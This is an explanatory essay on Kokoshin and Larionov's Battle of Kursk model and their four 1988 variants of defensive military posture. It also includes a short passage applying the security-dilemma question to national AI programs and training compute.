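# The Battle of Kursk model and the four Soviet variants of defensive posture, with their possible use for national AI programs

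## What problem were Kokoshin and Larionov trying to solve?

The Battle of Kursk model is a late Cold War idea about how a powerful army could arm itself for defense. The Soviet civilian analyst Andrei Kokoshin and the retired Soviet general Valentin Larionov proposed it in August 1987. At Kursk in the summer of 1943, the Red Army was strong enough to attack but let the Germans attack first, stopped them, and then counterattacked. Kokoshin and Larionov argued that this battle was worth studying for the two alliances facing each other in Europe, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and the US-led NATO. If each side's defense were clearly stronger than the other side's attack, neither would gain much by striking first, and both could live with smaller armies.

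Kokoshin and Larionov published two relevant articles in the same Moscow monthly on world economics and politics. The first, "The Battle of Kursk in the Light of Contemporary Defense Doctrine" (August 1987), covers only the battle. An English translation is in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Union World Economy & International Relations* (1987), a US government series. The second, published in June 1988, sets out four variants of how two opposed alliances might arm, from mutual readiness to attack down to forces unable to attack. Kipp (1990), in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization*, called the four a "de-escalation ladder". Kursk is the second variant, an intermediate stage on that ladder. Bellamy and Lahnstein (1990), in *The New Soviet Defensive Policy*, saw reliable signs that Soviet planners preferred the third.

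### Europe in the mid-1980s

The Soviet Union kept large, tank-heavy forces in Eastern Europe and trained them for fast offensives in the first days of a war. According to Kipp, a historian at the US Army's Soviet Army Studies Office, they had orders to carry the fighting onto enemy territory at once, and their first targets were NATO's nuclear weapons and command posts. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then Chief of the General Staff, told an American audience in July 1988 that Soviet commanders treated the offensive as the main method of warfare because of the experience of the Second World War, a reason that need not have involved conquest.

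Western planners focused on Soviet tanks. *Checking Soviet Armor's Threat to NATO* (1988), an American policy paper, put the Soviet tank force at more than twice the size of all of NATO's. The paper argued for better anti-tank weapons, so its figure is better evidence of Western perception than of the true balance, although the Warsaw Pact later acknowledged that its ground forces were stronger. Because NATO doubted that it could hold with conventional weapons alone, it relied on the threat of nuclear weapons. A surprise tank attack could therefore have ended in nuclear war, with very little time for anyone to decide how to respond.

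Each alliance then read the other's remedy as a new threat. In 1981 the Soviet army held a large exercise, Zapad-81, that showed a mobile formation meant to break deep into NATO's rear. Kipp traces NATO's Follow-On Forces Attack plan to that exercise. Under the plan, long-range conventional weapons would hit the second wave of Soviet troops before it reached the front. The exercise can hardly have been the only cause, since NATO's staff submitted its final proposals about a month later. The US Army adopted a related concept, AirLand Battle, in 1982. NATO saw such strikes as a way to repair a weak defense, but in 1985 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Akhromeyev's predecessor, described AirLand Battle as a plan for surprise attack by air, sea and land, followed by an offensive to seize territory. The Soviet General Staff treated the difference between the two Western concepts as minor, since either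 would have broken up the reserves that its own plans depended on.

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, the second state responds, and both may end up worse off. For example, a country that fears invasion might move 500 tanks to its border. Its neighbor sees the tanks but cannot tell whether they are meant to stop an invasion or lead one, so it brings up 500 of its own. The first country now has more reason to fear an invasion than it did at the start, even though neither country wanted a war.

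Soviet secrecy made the security dilemma worse, and so did the surprise invasion of Czechoslovakia by Soviet-led troops in 1968 and the surprise Soviet seizure of Kabul in 1979. Some Western observers denied that there was a dilemma, since that would require both sides to mainly want safety. William Scott, a retired US Air Force colonel who had twice been an attaché in Moscow, took this view in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* (1988). He quoted former Defense Secretary Harold Brown's remark that the Soviets built weapons both when the Americans did and when they stopped.

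Brown's line is a quip, and Kipp's account is more mixed. He blames Soviet secrecy and ideology, but also a Western sense of vulnerability that often distorted the threat. The proposal does not depend on settling this dispute, because an army that plainly cannot invade is reassuring whether its government is frightened or ambitious, provided that the neighbor can check. Kokoshin and Larionov also wanted checks, including on-site inspections.

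### What "defensive" can mean

Such an army has to be defensive in its posture, meaning what its forces are built, placed and prepared to do, as distinct from what its government says it intends. Even then, "defensive" is ambiguous unless the level of war is specified. The tactical level covers single battles, the operational level covers campaigns by armies and groups of armies, and the strategic level covers the war as a whole. A battalion that retakes a village attacks at the tactical level, while several armies that surround an enemy force over three weeks attack at the operational level. A government may be sincerely defensive at the strategic level, in that it will never start a war, and still plan to fight any war by invading its opponent. Even a very defensive army needs small attacks to recover lost ground.

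A counteroffensive is a large attack that a defender launches after absorbing or stopping the enemy's attack. Counteroffensives pose a problem for any defensive doctrine, because a country can usually use the same tanks to drive out an invader or to start an invasion.

A deliberate defense is one that a side chooses and prepares in advance even though it could have attacked. (Translations from the period render the same Russian term as "premeditated defense.") In 1979, General Vasily Turchenko contrasted it with "imposed" defense, which circumstances force on an army, and gave Kursk as an example of deliberate defense. Akhromeyev used the battle in the same way in 1984. Kokoshin and Larionov took the analogy from these military discussions, but while Turchenko wanted a defense that would help the Soviet side win, they wanted one that would also calm the opponent.

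In this they drew on a Western debate about non-offensive defense, which means forces designed to defend well and to be of little use for attacking another country. Their translators wrote "nonprovocative defense". Western politicians and scientists had been proposing versions of it for some years, and the August 1987 article cites with approval a remark by Anatoly Dobrynin, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee, that this was "a search in a prudent direction". The article closes with the condition that the authors hoped arms reductions would bring about, for which a convenient name is mutual defensive superiority: each side's defense is stronger than the other side's attack. If D stands for the strength of a side's defense and O for the strength of its offense, the condition for sides 1 and 2 is

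D₁ > O₂ and D₂ > O₁.

Equal numbers do not guarantee that both inequalities hold. Two armies with the same number of tanks may each be able to overrun the other by moving first, in which case both inequalities fail. Two sides with unequal forces could also meet the condition. The condition compares each side's defense with the other's ability to attack, and both depend on the kinds of weapons and their positions as well as their number.

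### A civilian and a general

Kokoshin was 41 when the first article appeared. An engineer by training, he was a deputy director of the Institute for US and Canadian Studies, part of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and had worked as an expert on disarmament treaties. He also supervised the institute's laboratory for artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling. Its staff built computer models of strategic stability, roughly the condition in which neither side has good reason to strike first, and the General Staff later took over the models. Larionov was a major general and a military theorist. *The Evolution of Military Art*, a history that the Soviet military press published in 1987, lists him as its first author.

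The way the Soviet state divided up military thinking helps to explain the partnership. The Party set the political side of doctrine, which covered what wars were for and who the enemy was. The armed forces had primary responsibility for the military-technical side, which covered how to build, train and use the troops, though the Party leadership had the final say. A civilian researcher could write about peaceful intentions without intruding on the military's field, but how anti-tank guns hold up against massed armor was a military question. A general's name on a claim about it presumably made it harder for officers to dismiss. In May 1987 Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of the leading reformers around the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, had also encouraged such partnerships, calling in the Party journal *Kommunist* for social scientists and foreign-policy specialists to work closely with military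 scientists on a new doctrine. Kokoshin called the hybrid field "military-political science".

They published openly in the journal of another Academy body, the Institute of World Economy and International Relations. Between the two joint articles, Kokoshin continued the argument in a *Pravda* piece on 21 August 1987 and in his own January 1988 article on the development of offense and defense, which appears in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Union World Economy & International Relations* (1988). In 1989 he, Larionov and two colleagues developed the four variants at greater length in a booklet.

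### The declaration of 29 May 1987

Kokoshin and Larionov were responding to a promise that the Soviet leadership had already made. On 29 May 1987, in Berlin, the leaders of the Warsaw Pact states signed a statement in which they declared their military doctrine strictly defensive and ruled out military force as a way to settle any dispute. They also said that arms reductions in Europe should aim to leave each side able to defend itself but without the means for a surprise attack or for offensive operations in general. They offered NATO talks about the doctrines of both alliances. Three weeks earlier, the Polish leadership had proposed something similar for Central Europe, the Jaruzelski Plan, which would gradually withdraw the weapons best suited to surprise attack and change doctrines until each side could recognize the other's as defensive.

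Western reactions to the declaration ranged from dismissing it as propaganda to waiting hopefully. Part of the trouble was that to Western officers "doctrine" meant the principles by which forces fight, while to Soviet officers it meant a whole system of state policy on war. Scott made a sharper complaint in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A 1971 Soviet officer's handbook had called the country's doctrine offensive. So had a book from the Academy of Sciences, until a new edition after the 1981 Party Congress replaced "offensive" with "defensive". A 1987 book for officers then explained that only the political side of the doctrine was defensive, and that the military-technical side still called for attack once a war had begun. Scott concluded that no immediate change in the forces was in sight. He was writing in March 1988, some nine months before Gorbachev announced unilateral cuts, and his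 evidence is mostly about wording. But his warning was fair, because the declaration by itself gave NATO planners no reason to move their forces.

The declaration did not settle what a defensive army would look like in practice. The August 1987 article, in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's translation, lists what an exclusively defensive doctrine ought to change: the numbers of troops, their structure, weapons, deployment and training, and the war plans. Each item leaves room for dispute, for example over how many tanks a defensive division may keep and how far from the border it should stand. Another question is whether the division must be able to win back lost ground and, if so, whether it should stop at the frontier.

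Soviet spokesmen gave conflicting explanations of the same doctrine. In *Pravda* that August, Kokoshin wrote that the armed forces would repel aggression mainly by defensive operations. Dmitry Yazov, the new Minister of Defense, wrote in the same year that the armed forces must be able to mount "a decisive offensive" after stopping an attack. Another problem was how long a government would need to turn a defensive army back into an offensive one by bringing tanks forward again and retraining the crews. This reconversion time determines how much warning the other side gets.

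Kokoshin and Larionov regarded lower tension between conventional forces as a precondition for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. They also thought that a war fought only with conventional weapons remained possible despite the nuclear arsenals. Soviet officers still learned that only a decisive offensive brings victory. Kokoshin and Larionov denied that this held for nuclear war, and asked what sort of victory it would be to advance across a devastated zone of death. They needed a different argument for conventional war, so they looked to the Battle of Kursk for evidence that a strong army could stand on the defensive and not lose by it.

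### The same question for AI programs

A government that builds up artificial intelligence for its own security can set off the same chain of suspicion. It may call its program defensive, but a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful both to engineers who repair them and to attackers who exploit them, and a rival cannot tell from the model which use the government intends. Kokoshin and Larionov's question about armies can also be asked of a national AI program. What would it look like if it were built to defend and could do little else? They warned against direct analogies even between the Kursk of 1943 and the Europe of 1987, so any graded set of AI postures is a new construction that borrows their question and needs its own evidence. The closest equivalent to a tank count is computing power, the amount of arithmetic that a program's chips can perform. A rival who learned the size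 of a frontier training run, the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models, would still have to guess what the model was for. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days of running nonstop at full speed.

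## What happened at Kursk, and what did the 1987 article take from it?

Over the winter of 1942–43 the Red Army destroyed a German army at Stalingrad and then drove west until its tank units had outrun their supplies. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein struck back and retook Kharkov in March. When the spring mud stopped both armies, the Soviets held a bulge in the front line around the city of Kursk, about 250 km from north to south and 160 km from east to west, with German troops on three sides.

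### The decision to wait

Stalin and some of his generals wanted to attack as soon as the ground dried. In a letter of 8 April, Marshal Georgy Zhukov advised Stalin to wait. Zhukov expected a German tank offensive against the bulge. He proposed to let the Germans exhaust themselves and lose their tanks against prepared defenses, then bring up fresh reserves for a general offensive. Stalin agreed at a meeting on 12 April. Kokoshin and Larionov describe him as slow to accept such an unusual plan. His hesitation is understandable, since Soviet defenses had given way under the German summer offensives of 1941 and 1942.

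Good intelligence made waiting less risky. In a footnote to the article, which the Foreign Broadcast Information Service also translated, Kokoshin and Larionov credit Soviet intelligence with a considerable part of the victory. It had found out where the Germans would attack, with which forces and, eventually, when.

By Kokoshin and Larionov's account, some of Hitler's senior officers also wanted to stay on the defensive and wear the Red Army down, and Manstein at first proposed to let the Soviets advance and then hit them from the side. Hitler refused to risk losing the industry of the Donbas and the resources of Ukraine. He chose an offensive, Operation Citadel, in which one tank force from the north and another from the south would cut through the base of the bulge, meet east of Kursk within two days and trap the Soviet armies inside. Success would shorten the German line by 370 km and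 free as many as 20 divisions. In his mid-April order, Hitler planned to attack in early May, but he postponed several times, largely to wait for new tanks, so the Red Army had almost three months to dig in.

### How the defenses worked

The Soviet defense depended on stopping the German tanks. David Glantz, a US Army colonel and Kipp's colleague at the Soviet Army Studies Office, described the defenses down to individual battalions in *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943* (1986).

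In the threatened sectors, an infantry corps of three divisions held two belts. The first had three lines of trenches and firing positions and was 5 or 6 km deep. The second lay 10 to 15 km further back, far enough that attackers who broke through the first would have to regroup and move their artillery before attacking the second. A third belt followed, and behind it the Soviets dug reserve lines as far back as the river Don. Kokoshin and Larionov count eight belts and lines with a total depth of up to 300 km, though troops never fully occupied the rearmost ones.

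The basic unit within the belts was the anti-tank strongpoint. Each division had nine to twelve strongpoints, each with four to six anti-tank guns, six to nine anti-tank rifles and several machine guns inside an infantry company's position. Mines and ditches slowed the German tanks within range of the guns, while infantry and artillery fired on the soldiers accompanying the tanks. If tanks got through, small detachments of engineers laid new mines across their path. A corps kept 500 to 700 mines ready for this.

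Soviet troops placed these weapons far more densely than in earlier battles. At the end of 1942 they had two to five anti-tank guns per kilometer of front. Kokoshin and Larionov give a figure of up to 23 for the most threatened sectors at Kursk. Glantz puts the minefields at 1,500 anti-tank and 1,700 anti-personnel mines per kilometer. This was about four times the density at Moscow in 1941. In one division's sector, mines destroyed or disabled 17 of the 40 tanks in the first German assault.

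Two Soviet "fronts", or groups of armies, held the bulge, with the Central Front in the north and the Voronezh Front in the south. A third, the Steppe Front, waited behind them with five ordinary armies, a tank army and more than 1,600 tanks. It could block a German breakthrough or launch its own attack.

### Citadel and the Soviet counteroffensives

The Germans attacked early on 5 July, a few hours after Soviet guns had shelled their waiting troops. Crow's master's thesis at the US Army's staff college, *An Operational Level Analysis of Soviet Armored Formations in the Deliberate Defense* (1985), contrasts the methods of the two German forces. In the north, General Walter Model sent infantry ahead to open a gap for his tank divisions. In the south, Manstein was short of infantry and put masses of 50 to 100 tanks into the first wave.

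Model's method led to a slow battle with heavy losses. Much of the fighting took place around the railway station at Ponyri, where the Soviet 81st Rifle Division lost 2,518 of its roughly 8,000 men in two days. Soviet commanders then supported the next division in line with 380 guns, more than any other defending infantry division received during the war in the east. By 12 July the Germans had advanced 2 to 12 km in this sector and could go no further.

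The southern defenses came closer to failing. Manstein's tanks broke into the forward Soviet divisions on the first day, and General Nikolai Vatutin, who commanded the Voronezh Front, had to commit a tank army that evening. Over the following week the Germans got through both belts in two places and reached the open ground behind them, up to 35 km from their starting point. Crow adds that the Soviets had misread important parts of the German plan. On 12 July, near the village of Prokhorovka, the Germans ran into the 5th Guards Tank Army, which the Soviet command had brought forward from the Steppe Front. The tank battle there ended Manstein's chance of reaching Kursk.

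The landing of American and British troops in Sicily on 10 July also helped to end Citadel. Hitler called off the offensive within days, partly to send forces to Italy. Kokoshin and Larionov mention German fears of an Allied invasion but not the landing itself.

On the day of the battle at Prokhorovka, Soviet armies north of Kursk attacked the German-held bulge around Orel. In the south, Soviet forces attacked toward Belgorod and Kharkov on 3 August and had retaken Kharkov by 23 August. The attacks then spread along some 2,000 km of the front, and by November Soviet troops had crossed the Dnieper and taken Kiev.

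### Strengths and losses

Historians commonly give the following figures for the defensive phase of the battle.

| Defensive phase, July 1943 | Soviet | German | Soviet-to-German ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 1,910,361 | 780,900 | 2.4 |
| Tanks and assault guns | 5,128 | 2,928 | 1.8 |
| Guns and mortars | 25,013 | 9,966 | 2.5 |
| Casualties | 177,847 | 54,182 | 3.3 |
| Tanks and assault guns destroyed | 1,614–1,956 | 252–323 | 5 to 8 |

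The tank strengths agree fairly well with older work. In 1986 Glantz counted about 2,700 German tanks and assault guns and more than 4,900 in the three Soviet fronts, again a ratio of 1.8. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts only combat troops and finds 1.43 million Soviet to 518,000 German, or 2.8 to 1. The Soviet totals include the Steppe Front, only part of which fought in this phase. Without it, the Soviet advantage falls to 1.7 to 1 in men and, on Glantz's figures, to 1.2 to 1 in tanks.

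The Soviet defenders greatly outnumbered the Germans but still lost more than three men for every German lost. Soviet losses were also higher as a share of the troops involved, at 9.3 percent against 6.9 percent. The two casualty counts may not cover exactly the same days, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Kursk does not support the idea that a defender can expect to lose fewer men than the attacker. It also cannot show whether the same defenses would have held against an opponent of equal size.

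Part of the explanation is that German soldiers and junior officers were often better trained. Another part is that the Soviets counterattacked as well as defending from their trenches. On 6 July, for example, Soviet tank and infantry corps in the north counterattacked the main German force and gained only one or two kilometers. Crow concludes that the Soviets prepared superbly but fell short in handling large tank formations, which carried out many of the counterattacks.

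A fairer test of the defense might be to compare it with the same army's losses when it attacked. The Red Army suffered about 863,000 casualties in the whole battle, up to 23 August, almost four-fifths of them in the counteroffensives. According to German medical records, the Germans lost between 165,000 and 203,000 men over the same period. On those figures, the Red Army lost 3.3 men for each German while it defended and between 4.6 and 6.2 once it attacked, which favors defense. But estimates of German losses based on unit strengths are about twice as high, and would lower the ratio for the counteroffensives to about 2, which would favor attack. The casualty figures are therefore too uncertain to confirm or refute Kokoshin and Larionov's claim that defense is "the most economical method of operations".

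### What Kokoshin and Larionov argued

Most of the August 1987 article retells the battle, drawing conclusions along the way. It begins with the disasters of 1941, which it blames on Stalin's misjudgment of the main German thrust and a prewar neglect of defense. According to the article, some Soviet leaders had been so attached to the idea of carrying any war onto enemy territory at once that they hardly prepared to fight on Soviet territory. Most Soviet readers in 1987 would have noticed the resemblance to current war plans.

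Glantz (1990), in *The Nature and Contemporary Implications of Soviet Military Strategy*, takes a different view of 1941, arguing that Soviet strategy had become clearly defensive in the year before the German invasion, after the fall of France alarmed the General Staff. He thinks later Soviet writers exaggerated the neglect of defense, in considerable part to discredit Stalin. If he is right, the Soviet Union tried a strategic defense in 1941 and it failed. The success at Kursk would then owe less to a change of attitude than to the three months of digging and the far greater number of guns and mines.

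Military theorists since Carl von Clausewitz had taught that defense is the stronger form of fighting and that weaker armies therefore resort to it. Kokoshin and Larionov write that at Kursk, for the first time in the history of war, the more powerful side chose to defend. They offer no survey of other wars to support this very large claim, but their argument depends only on the more modest point that a strong army can have good reasons to let its enemy attack first. A Soviet officer of the 1980s who saw defense as an admission of weakness could find a respectable counterexample in Kursk.

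The 1987 article understates the Red Army's strength. It says the Red Army had "no fewer forces" than the Germans in the Kursk sector and was superior by some measures. With 2.4 Soviet soldiers for every German, the battle looks more like a large army beating a smaller one than like defense beating offense. The article does point out that the Germans massed their troops in narrow sectors, and it gives them an advantage in the north of 12 to 1 in men and 11 to 1 in tanks. Those ratios could apply only to the strip of ground where the first assault fell, before any reserves arrived.

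The 1987 article concludes from the fighting that a well-prepared position defense, which holds fortified ground instead of trading it for time, can withstand a modern tank offensive. It stresses how formidable that offensive was. The new German tanks had front armor that the standard 45-mm Soviet anti-tank gun could not pierce, and German planners expected to finish the operation in four days. Kokoshin and Larionov call the defense invincible and write that the enemy never broke through deeper than the first army defensive line. Their own figure of 35 km for the southern advance is hard to reconcile with this, because the two belts of an infantry corps together were only 15 to 20 km deep. Glantz states that the Germans in the south got through both belts. In his account, the belts still weakened the German tank divisions so badly that the Soviet reserves could stop them. His account supports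 fortifications with tank armies behind them more strongly than fortifications alone.

Kokoshin and Larionov say less about surprise. They note that the Germans placed big hopes in surprise and speed and that Soviet intelligence had discovered the plan. They also call the three months of preparation a luxury that the army enjoyed only once in the war. Kursk was therefore a defense against an expected attack. In the 1980s each alliance feared an attack that it would not see coming, and the battle provides no evidence of how a defense would hold up against one. One could argue that a peacetime defense would not need three months of warning, since soldiers could dig the trenches and plan the minefields years ahead. Kokoshin and Larionov do not make this argument, but they do want the two alliances to reduce and ban the weapons most suitable for a surprise attack, which would make such an attack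 harder to launch.

The last part of the 1987 article's case concerns modern weapons, which by then were very different from those of 1943. It argues that each advance in offensive weapons sooner or later meets a defensive answer. Heavy machine guns brought the fronts of the First World War to a standstill, and anti-tank guns and mines limited the tank in the Second. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, guided missiles caused more than half of the aircraft losses and up to 70 percent of the tank losses. The article suggests that the next answer might be a system for scattering mines from aircraft and missiles in front of an advancing army. It claims only that the defense may regain the advantage, and this caution is wise, because a weapon that stops tanks can also protect an invader from a tank counterattack. Egyptian infantry carried many of those anti-tank missiles across the Suez Canal in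 the surprise attack that opened the 1973 war.

Mutual defensive superiority requires each side's defense to be stronger than the other's offense, and all of this evidence concerns only the Soviet defense. If the Soviets are side 1 and the Germans side 2, the battle up to 12 July is evidence that D₁ > O₂. The other inequality, D₂ > O₁, failed within weeks, when the German defenses at Orel and Kharkov gave way to the Soviet offensive.

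### Was Kursk a defensive operation at all?

Kokoshin and Larionov mention the Soviet counteroffensive only in passing. In 1990, Glantz objected to treating Kursk as a model of defense without the counteroffensive. He was responding to the "Kursk model" as Western and Soviet analysts discussed it after the 1988 article, which made it the second of four variants. Glantz wrote that the Soviet operation was "inherently offensive in its intent" and that the defense was a prudent first stage. Well before the Germans attacked, Soviet planners had worked out the later attacks in detail and sketched the advance to the Dnieper that would follow. The Soviets were going to launch a major offensive that summer in any case, and only its form and timing were undecided.

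The record supports him on the facts. Zhukov's letter of 8 April already set out both the defense and the general offensive to follow. The timing fits too. The attack on Orel began on 12 July, just as the German advance in the north was running out of strength, and no staff could have improvised it by then. Glantz's 1986 study had already described two planned counterstrokes, one at Orel to begin during the German offensive and one in the south to follow once the Germans had stalled.

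Kokoshin and Larionov even give some evidence for his side. They report that the German General Staff expected a Soviet offensive as soon as the spring floods were over and wanted to strike first. German planners believed, "not without reason" as Kokoshin and Larionov concede, that the Soviet reserves east of Kursk were there for a summer offensive. So the Soviet ability to attack was one of Hitler's motives for attacking first. If a defensive posture is meant to remove an opponent's reasons for striking, the Soviet posture at Kursk did not do so.

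Neither of them seems to have published a direct answer to Glantz, but their article suggests one. They never claimed that the Soviet command had peaceful intentions in 1943. They wrote that the defenses at Kursk had "entirely different motives" from the ones they were proposing, which would rest on an understanding between the two sides in peacetime. They were asking whether a prepared defense can stop a powerful attack, and the defender's later plans hardly affect the answer. In the north, the defense fairly clearly did stop the attack, because the Germans were exhausted by the time the Orel offensive could affect them. Glantz himself had concluded in 1986 that Kursk proved that defenses could counter blitzkrieg, the German method of fast breakthroughs by massed tanks.

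The location of the counteroffensives also matters. Orel, Belgorod and Kharkov were Soviet cities under German occupation, so the Red Army was retaking its own territory rather than invading another country. Even a strictly defensive state would presumably want that ability. But the Red Army did not stop at the old Soviet border, which weakens this argument. The offensives that began at Kursk continued, with pauses, until Soviet troops reached Berlin in 1945, and an observer in July 1943 could not have told from the Red Army's tanks how far it would advance.

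Glantz is therefore more convincing about posture, since the Steppe Front was as ready to attack as it was to defend. Kokoshin and Larionov's narrower claim, that thorough preparation can stop massed tanks, is better supported. It is less clear whether anyone could adopt the defensive half of the plan without the rest. The obvious way to make such an army less threatening would be to remove its tank armies. That might have been possible in the north, although three tank corps from the 2nd Tank Army's sector helped to hold the line there. In the south, two tank armies had to fill the gap after the infantry's defensive belts gave way, and without them Manstein might well have reached Kursk.

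## What are the four variants of 1988?

Kokoshin and Larionov's second article, of June 1988, treats the Kursk combination of defense and counteroffensive as one of four ways for two alliances to face each other. IMEMO, the institute that publishes the journal, lists the article in its index *Authors by year* under the English title "Confrontation of General Purpose Forces in the Context of Ensuring Strategic Stability". General-purpose forces were roughly everything except the strategic nuclear forces, so the variants concern tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft rather than intercontinental missiles.

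The descriptions below come from two 1990 summaries, so the wording is not Kokoshin and Larionov's. Glantz gives each variant a paragraph and cites the June article. Bellamy and Lahnstein, a British analyst and an American officer, describe all four in one sentence and attribute them to "Soviet analysts" in general. Summaries this short must omit much of a nine-page article.

### The variants one by one

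In the first variant, both alliances keep strong offensive forces and intend to fight on enemy territory as soon as a war begins. Glantz's example is Europe before the First World War. In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium and France while French armies attacked in Lorraine. Both sides were following plans their general staffs had prepared in peacetime. Soviet analysts thought the Cold War followed the same pattern. Glantz adds that each side in this variant is bound to suspect the other's intentions.

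The second variant is the Kursk model, in which the defender absorbs a major enemy blow and then launches a decisive counteroffensive. In Bellamy and Lahnstein's version, the defender uses the first phase to draw in and weaken the enemy, and the counteroffensive continues into enemy territory.

In the third variant, each side can rout an invading army and drive it out, but the counteroffensive stops at the border. The usual example is Khalkhin Gol, a river near the eastern frontier of Mongolia where Soviet and Mongolian troops defeated a Japanese force in August 1939. Soviet analysts also cited the United Nations forces in the middle and later stages of the Korean War, and Glantz thought this might be the better example.

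In the fourth variant, neither side can attack above the tactical level. Bellamy and Lahnstein mention fortifications, strongpoints and small local counterattacks. They write that Soviet analysts used historical analogies for every variant, but neither they nor Glantz names one for the fourth. Two large rival alliances have probably never both disarmed this far, so a good example would be hard to find.

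Neither summary gives much detail about weapons and units, so the entries on forces for the second and third variants in the table below are inferences from how the Soviets fought at Kursk and from where each counteroffensive has to stop.

| Variant | Response to an attack | How far forces may go | Forces it needs | Forces it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Large-scale offensive at once | Deep into enemy territory | Strong offensive forces, ready at short notice | None | Europe before 1914; the Cold War, in the Soviet view |
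| Second | Defense, then a large counteroffensive | Into enemy territory | Deep fortified belts, with tank armies in reserve | None | Kursk, 1943 |
| Third | Defense, then a counteroffensive to expel the invader | Up to the border | Fortifications, with mobile forces able to beat an invading army | The means to sustain a deep advance | Khalkhin Gol, 1939; the later Korean War |
| Fourth | Defense with small local counterattacks | Short distances within the defended territory | Fortifications, strongpoints and small mobile units | All large formations able to attack | None in either summary |

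### Where the two summaries differ

The two summaries differ most on the first variant. Bellamy and Lahnstein describe an immediate counteroffensive after an enemy attack and count it among four models "for a defensive strategy". Glantz describes two alliances armed for attack, one or both of which may intend to attack. A government could adopt the variant Bellamy and Lahnstein describe and truthfully say that it would never start a war, whereas Glantz's description also covers a government that plans to start one.

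This difference matters less in practice because, as Bellamy and Lahnstein concede, forces for an immediate counteroffensive would be indistinguishable from offensive ones. The two descriptions therefore fit the same forces in the same positions and differ only in the intentions they attribute to the government. Glantz's description is more useful to an opponent, who has to plan against the forces he can see. Bellamy and Lahnstein's is closer to how Soviet officers had explained their doctrine, as defensive in its political aims but offensive once a war had begun.

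The summaries also differ on whether a variant describes one side or two. Bellamy and Lahnstein present four strategies that one country could adopt alone. Glantz mostly describes pairs of opponents, which fits the title of the June article better. The distinction matters most for the fourth variant, because a country that gave up its large attacking formations while its neighbor kept them could lose territory and be unable to retake it.

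A smaller difference is where the counteroffensive stops in the third variant. Glantz writes that it does not penetrate enemy territory, while Bellamy and Lahnstein write "enemy-held territory" in their summary. Taken literally, their version would not have allowed the Red Army to retake Orel and Kharkov in 1943. The wording is probably loose, because later in the article they write that the action remains within the territory the defender is protecting.

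For the fourth variant, Glantz cites a newspaper report of Kokoshin's testimony to the US House Armed Services Committee in March 1989. Glantz's description may therefore reflect how Kokoshin explained the idea to American legislators nine months after the article came out. But it agrees with Bellamy and Lahnstein's description on the essential point that neither side keeps more than a tactical ability to attack.

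### From the first variant to the second: timing and plans

Glantz thought the variants differed mainly in the balance of forces and each side's intentions. One can also compare them by what an army would have to change to move from one to the next.

An army that moves from the first variant to the second can keep all its tanks, but it has to write new war plans, train its troops to defend first, and prepare fortifications and minefields. The Steppe Front at Kursk was ready for either kind of plan.

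An opponent who only counted tanks would not notice the change. Kokoshin addressed this problem in his own article of January 1988, published in English in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *World Economy & International Relations* (1988). He proposed that the two alliances assess each other's overall ability to defend and to attack, as well as comparing numbers of divisions, tanks and aircraft. He accepted that this would take more complicated studies. The two sides did not even agree on the simple numbers, because official Soviet and Western publications counted differently.

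In the same article, Kokoshin reported that Colonel General Makhmut Gareyev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, had said the Soviet army would repel aggression mainly by defensive operations. Kokoshin thought that this partly answered Western questions about "operational maneuver groups", the formations that Soviet planners intended for deep advances into NATO's rear. But Gareyev's statement was about plans, and a maneuver group that waits until the enemy's attack has failed can still lead the counteroffensive. His statement is therefore compatible with the second variant and does not require the third.

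The second variant required little change from Soviet officers, since many of them already admired Kursk. Glantz cites a 1986 article in the Soviet *Military-Historical Journal* that described the deliberate defense there as the kind of posture Soviet forces should aim for in similar circumstances. Soviet theorists later illustrated their new defensiveness with Khalkhin Gol instead of Kursk, and Glantz thought this was also because of the offensive side of Kursk.

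### From the second to the third: reach

The third variant still requires an army that can defeat the enemy's main force, but the army should not be able to follow that force home. For this limit to be part of the army's posture, the army has to lack something it would need for a deep advance, such as fuel, supply trucks or bridging equipment. An order to halt at the border is not enough, because an opponent cannot see it and the government could cancel it overnight.

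As a simplification, suppose a force can fight up to r kilometers from its supply depots, which are b kilometers behind the border. If r is at least b, the force can defend everything up to the border and advance r − b kilometers into the neighboring country. With depots 100 km behind the border, a force with a range of 120 km could advance 20 km, and one with a range of 400 km could advance 300 km. An army in the second variant wants r to be much larger than b, while an army in the third should keep the two nearly equal.

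In this example, an advance of 20 km would still seize a border town, so the third variant makes a deep invasion difficult but doesn't rule out a shallow one. The defender could also extend its reach by moving the depots forward or adding trucks, and an observer might see either measure as ordinary preparation.

The third variant also requires a government to accept that much of the fighting will take place on its own land and harm the people who live there. In his January article, Kokoshin described what happened when the Soviet leadership refused to accept this. In June 1941 the forward defensive line followed almost every bend of the frontier, following the slogan that the country would not yield an inch. This made the line longer and left large groups of troops in exposed bulges, where the Germans could surround them. A defense in depth avoids that danger.

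It is also unclear whose border counts when the defender is an alliance. If the defended territory included East Germany, the Soviet Union could keep its tank armies in central Europe and still claim to follow the third variant. If it included only the Soviet Union, those armies would have to withdraw to Soviet territory. Glantz touches on this question when he distinguishes Soviet forces that remain in Eastern Europe from forces that withdraw to "a national bastion".

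### From the third to the fourth: structure

An army in the third variant still has divisions that can maneuver together over tens of kilometers, and staffs trained to direct them. The fourth variant eliminates those divisions and leaves only troops in fortified positions, with small units nearby for local counterattacks. To return to the third variant, a government would have to form and equip new divisions and train their commanders, which should take far longer than moving supply depots.

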